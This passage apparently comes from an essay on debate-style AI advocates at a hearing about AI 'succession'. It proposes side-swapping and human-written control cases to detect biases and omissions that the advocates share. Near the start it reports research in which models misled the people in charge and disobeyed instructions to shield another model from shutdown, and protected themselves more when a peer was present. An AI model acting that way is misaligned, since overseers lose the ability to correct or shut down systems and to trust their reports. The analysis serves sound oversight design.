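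If organisers use a group of AI systems to check facts, adding one outsider with the right answer could make the others more likely to follow a wrong majority. Averaged across the different groupings, the study found that models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time. This rose to 21.4% when one participant from the other group gave the correct answer.

The most worrying work is about models protecting other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown, including by misleading the people in charge, though nobody had asked them to protect it. They did so even when the other model had been uncooperative, and more often when it had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. They also protected themselves more when another model was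 present.

The researchers, quoted by Fortune (2026), suggest the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The difference matters for succession because a system that dislikes harming anyone might protect humans too, while one that felt solidarity with AI might withhold evidence against AI. When other researchers replaced the threatened AI with a human employee facing dismissal, the four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI. That counts against solidarity, though either motive could make an advocate reluctant to publish something that would lead to another system's shutdown.

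### Why the skew might be small

None of this shows that an advocate would care what happened after the verdict. Developers could reward it only for winning, and it might then have no other stake. In DeepMind's fairly mild test, such a reward overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. An advocate that cared only about winning would also have strong reason to look for the best arguments for a side it didn't believe.

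Systems from rival developers may also differ more than the experiments on shared preferences suggest, because they have different training and different instructions about human oversight. The work on résumés and conformity gives some reason to think they would judge one another harshly. The advocates would have weeks to reason, and Soffer's models were much less easily swayed when they reasoned first.

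These are fairly good reasons to doubt that the advocates share a stake in the outcome, but weaker reasons to doubt that they make the same mistakes. A reward for winning motivates an advocate to look for its opponent's errors, but it doesn't help when neither advocate can recognise the error.

### Different developers

The simplest remedy is to choose the two advocates from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this. It found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer or had the same underlying design. But more accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer, so organisers who pick the most capable advocates may be picking those whose mistakes overlap most.

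Part of this convergence may be harmless. The paper notes that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models might agree on those. But Kohli's test of AI judges suggests that using models from different companies removes only some of the overlap.

Using advocates from different developers also reintroduces the problem of unequal skill. In Carro's debates, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time. If one company's advocate is that much better, the verdict may depend more on which company's model argued each side than on the arguments about succession.

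### Swapping sides

The organisers can measure a difference in skill by holding the hearing twice and having the advocates swap sides the second time. Each hearing needs different judges, because the first group will already have heard the arguments.

Suppose 70% of judges vote for succession when system A argues for it and system B argues against, and 50% do when the systems swap sides. If A's advantage is the same on both sides, evenly matched advocates would have produced the average, 60%. A's advantage over B is half the difference between the two results, or 10 points. Organisers who held only the first hearing would have overestimated the case for succession by that amount.

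This works because A's skill helps succession in one hearing and hurts it in the other. A leaning that both systems share would help the same side in both hearings. If both argue more persuasively for succession than against it, and this adds 10 points each time, the 60% would have been 50% without the leaning, which means the case itself is evenly balanced.

An omission shared by both systems has the same effect. Suppose neither mentions that AI advice on succession changes when someone rewords the question, and that mentioning it would have reduced the vote for succession by 25 points.

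| | Vote for succession when both omit the fact | Vote if the judges had heard it |
|---|---|---|
| A argues for, B against | 70% | 45% |
| B argues for, A against | 50% | 25% |
| Average | 60% | 35% |
| A's advantage over B | 10 points | 10 points |

The organisers see only the middle column. The average looks sensible, and so does the estimate of A's advantage, which is the same whether or not the judges know the fact. Repeating the hearing a hundred times would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 35%.

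### Human-written cases

A useful control is to have people write a case for each side without AI help and before reading the AI speeches. Other groups of judges can then read cases from every combination of human and AI advocates. The results might look like this, where each figure is the vote for succession.

| | AI argues against | Human argues against |
|---|---|---|
| AI argues for | 60% | 70% |
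| Human argues for | 40% | 50% |

When humans write the cases for both sides, succession gets 50% of the vote. Giving only the pro-succession side an AI advocate raises this to 70%, and giving only the opposing side one lowers it to 40%. The AI advocates help succession by 20 points and its opponents by 10, as would be expected if both leaned towards succession.

The same pattern could appear if the AI systems had found good arguments for succession that no person had thought of, which is what one would hope for from the hearing. To test this, the organisers could give those arguments to the human writers and let them revise both cases. If the human case for succession then did as well as the AI one, the arguments would probably explain the pattern.

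The organisers would need a lot of judges. With 100 for each of the two swapped AI hearings and 200 for the pair of human-written cases, the difference between 60% and 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so a leaning of that size would be only just detectable. The human writers also have to be evenly matched, and it may be easier to find eloquent opponents of succession than eloquent supporters.

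Nemeth's experiments suggest that the writers should believe what they write, and perhaps also appear before the judges. The Catholic Church has a precedent for hearing a sincere opponent. In 1983 it abolished the traditional post of devil's advocate, whose holders had argued against proposed saints since 1587. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but nobody could have dismissed it as insincere. A succession hearing could likewise call people who have publicly supported or opposed handover, in addition to the AI advocates.

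Using human writers is also the only one of these remedies likely to reveal a point that both AI advocates left out. A campaigner against superintelligence, for example, would certainly mention the option of not building it. The organisers could list every point in the human cases that neither AI advocate had raised, and require both to answer each one. They should also give the list to the independent investigator proposed in the previous section, who could check whether the advocates had known about the missing points. The human writers would probably also miss a fact buried in a company's test results, unless one of them had worked there.
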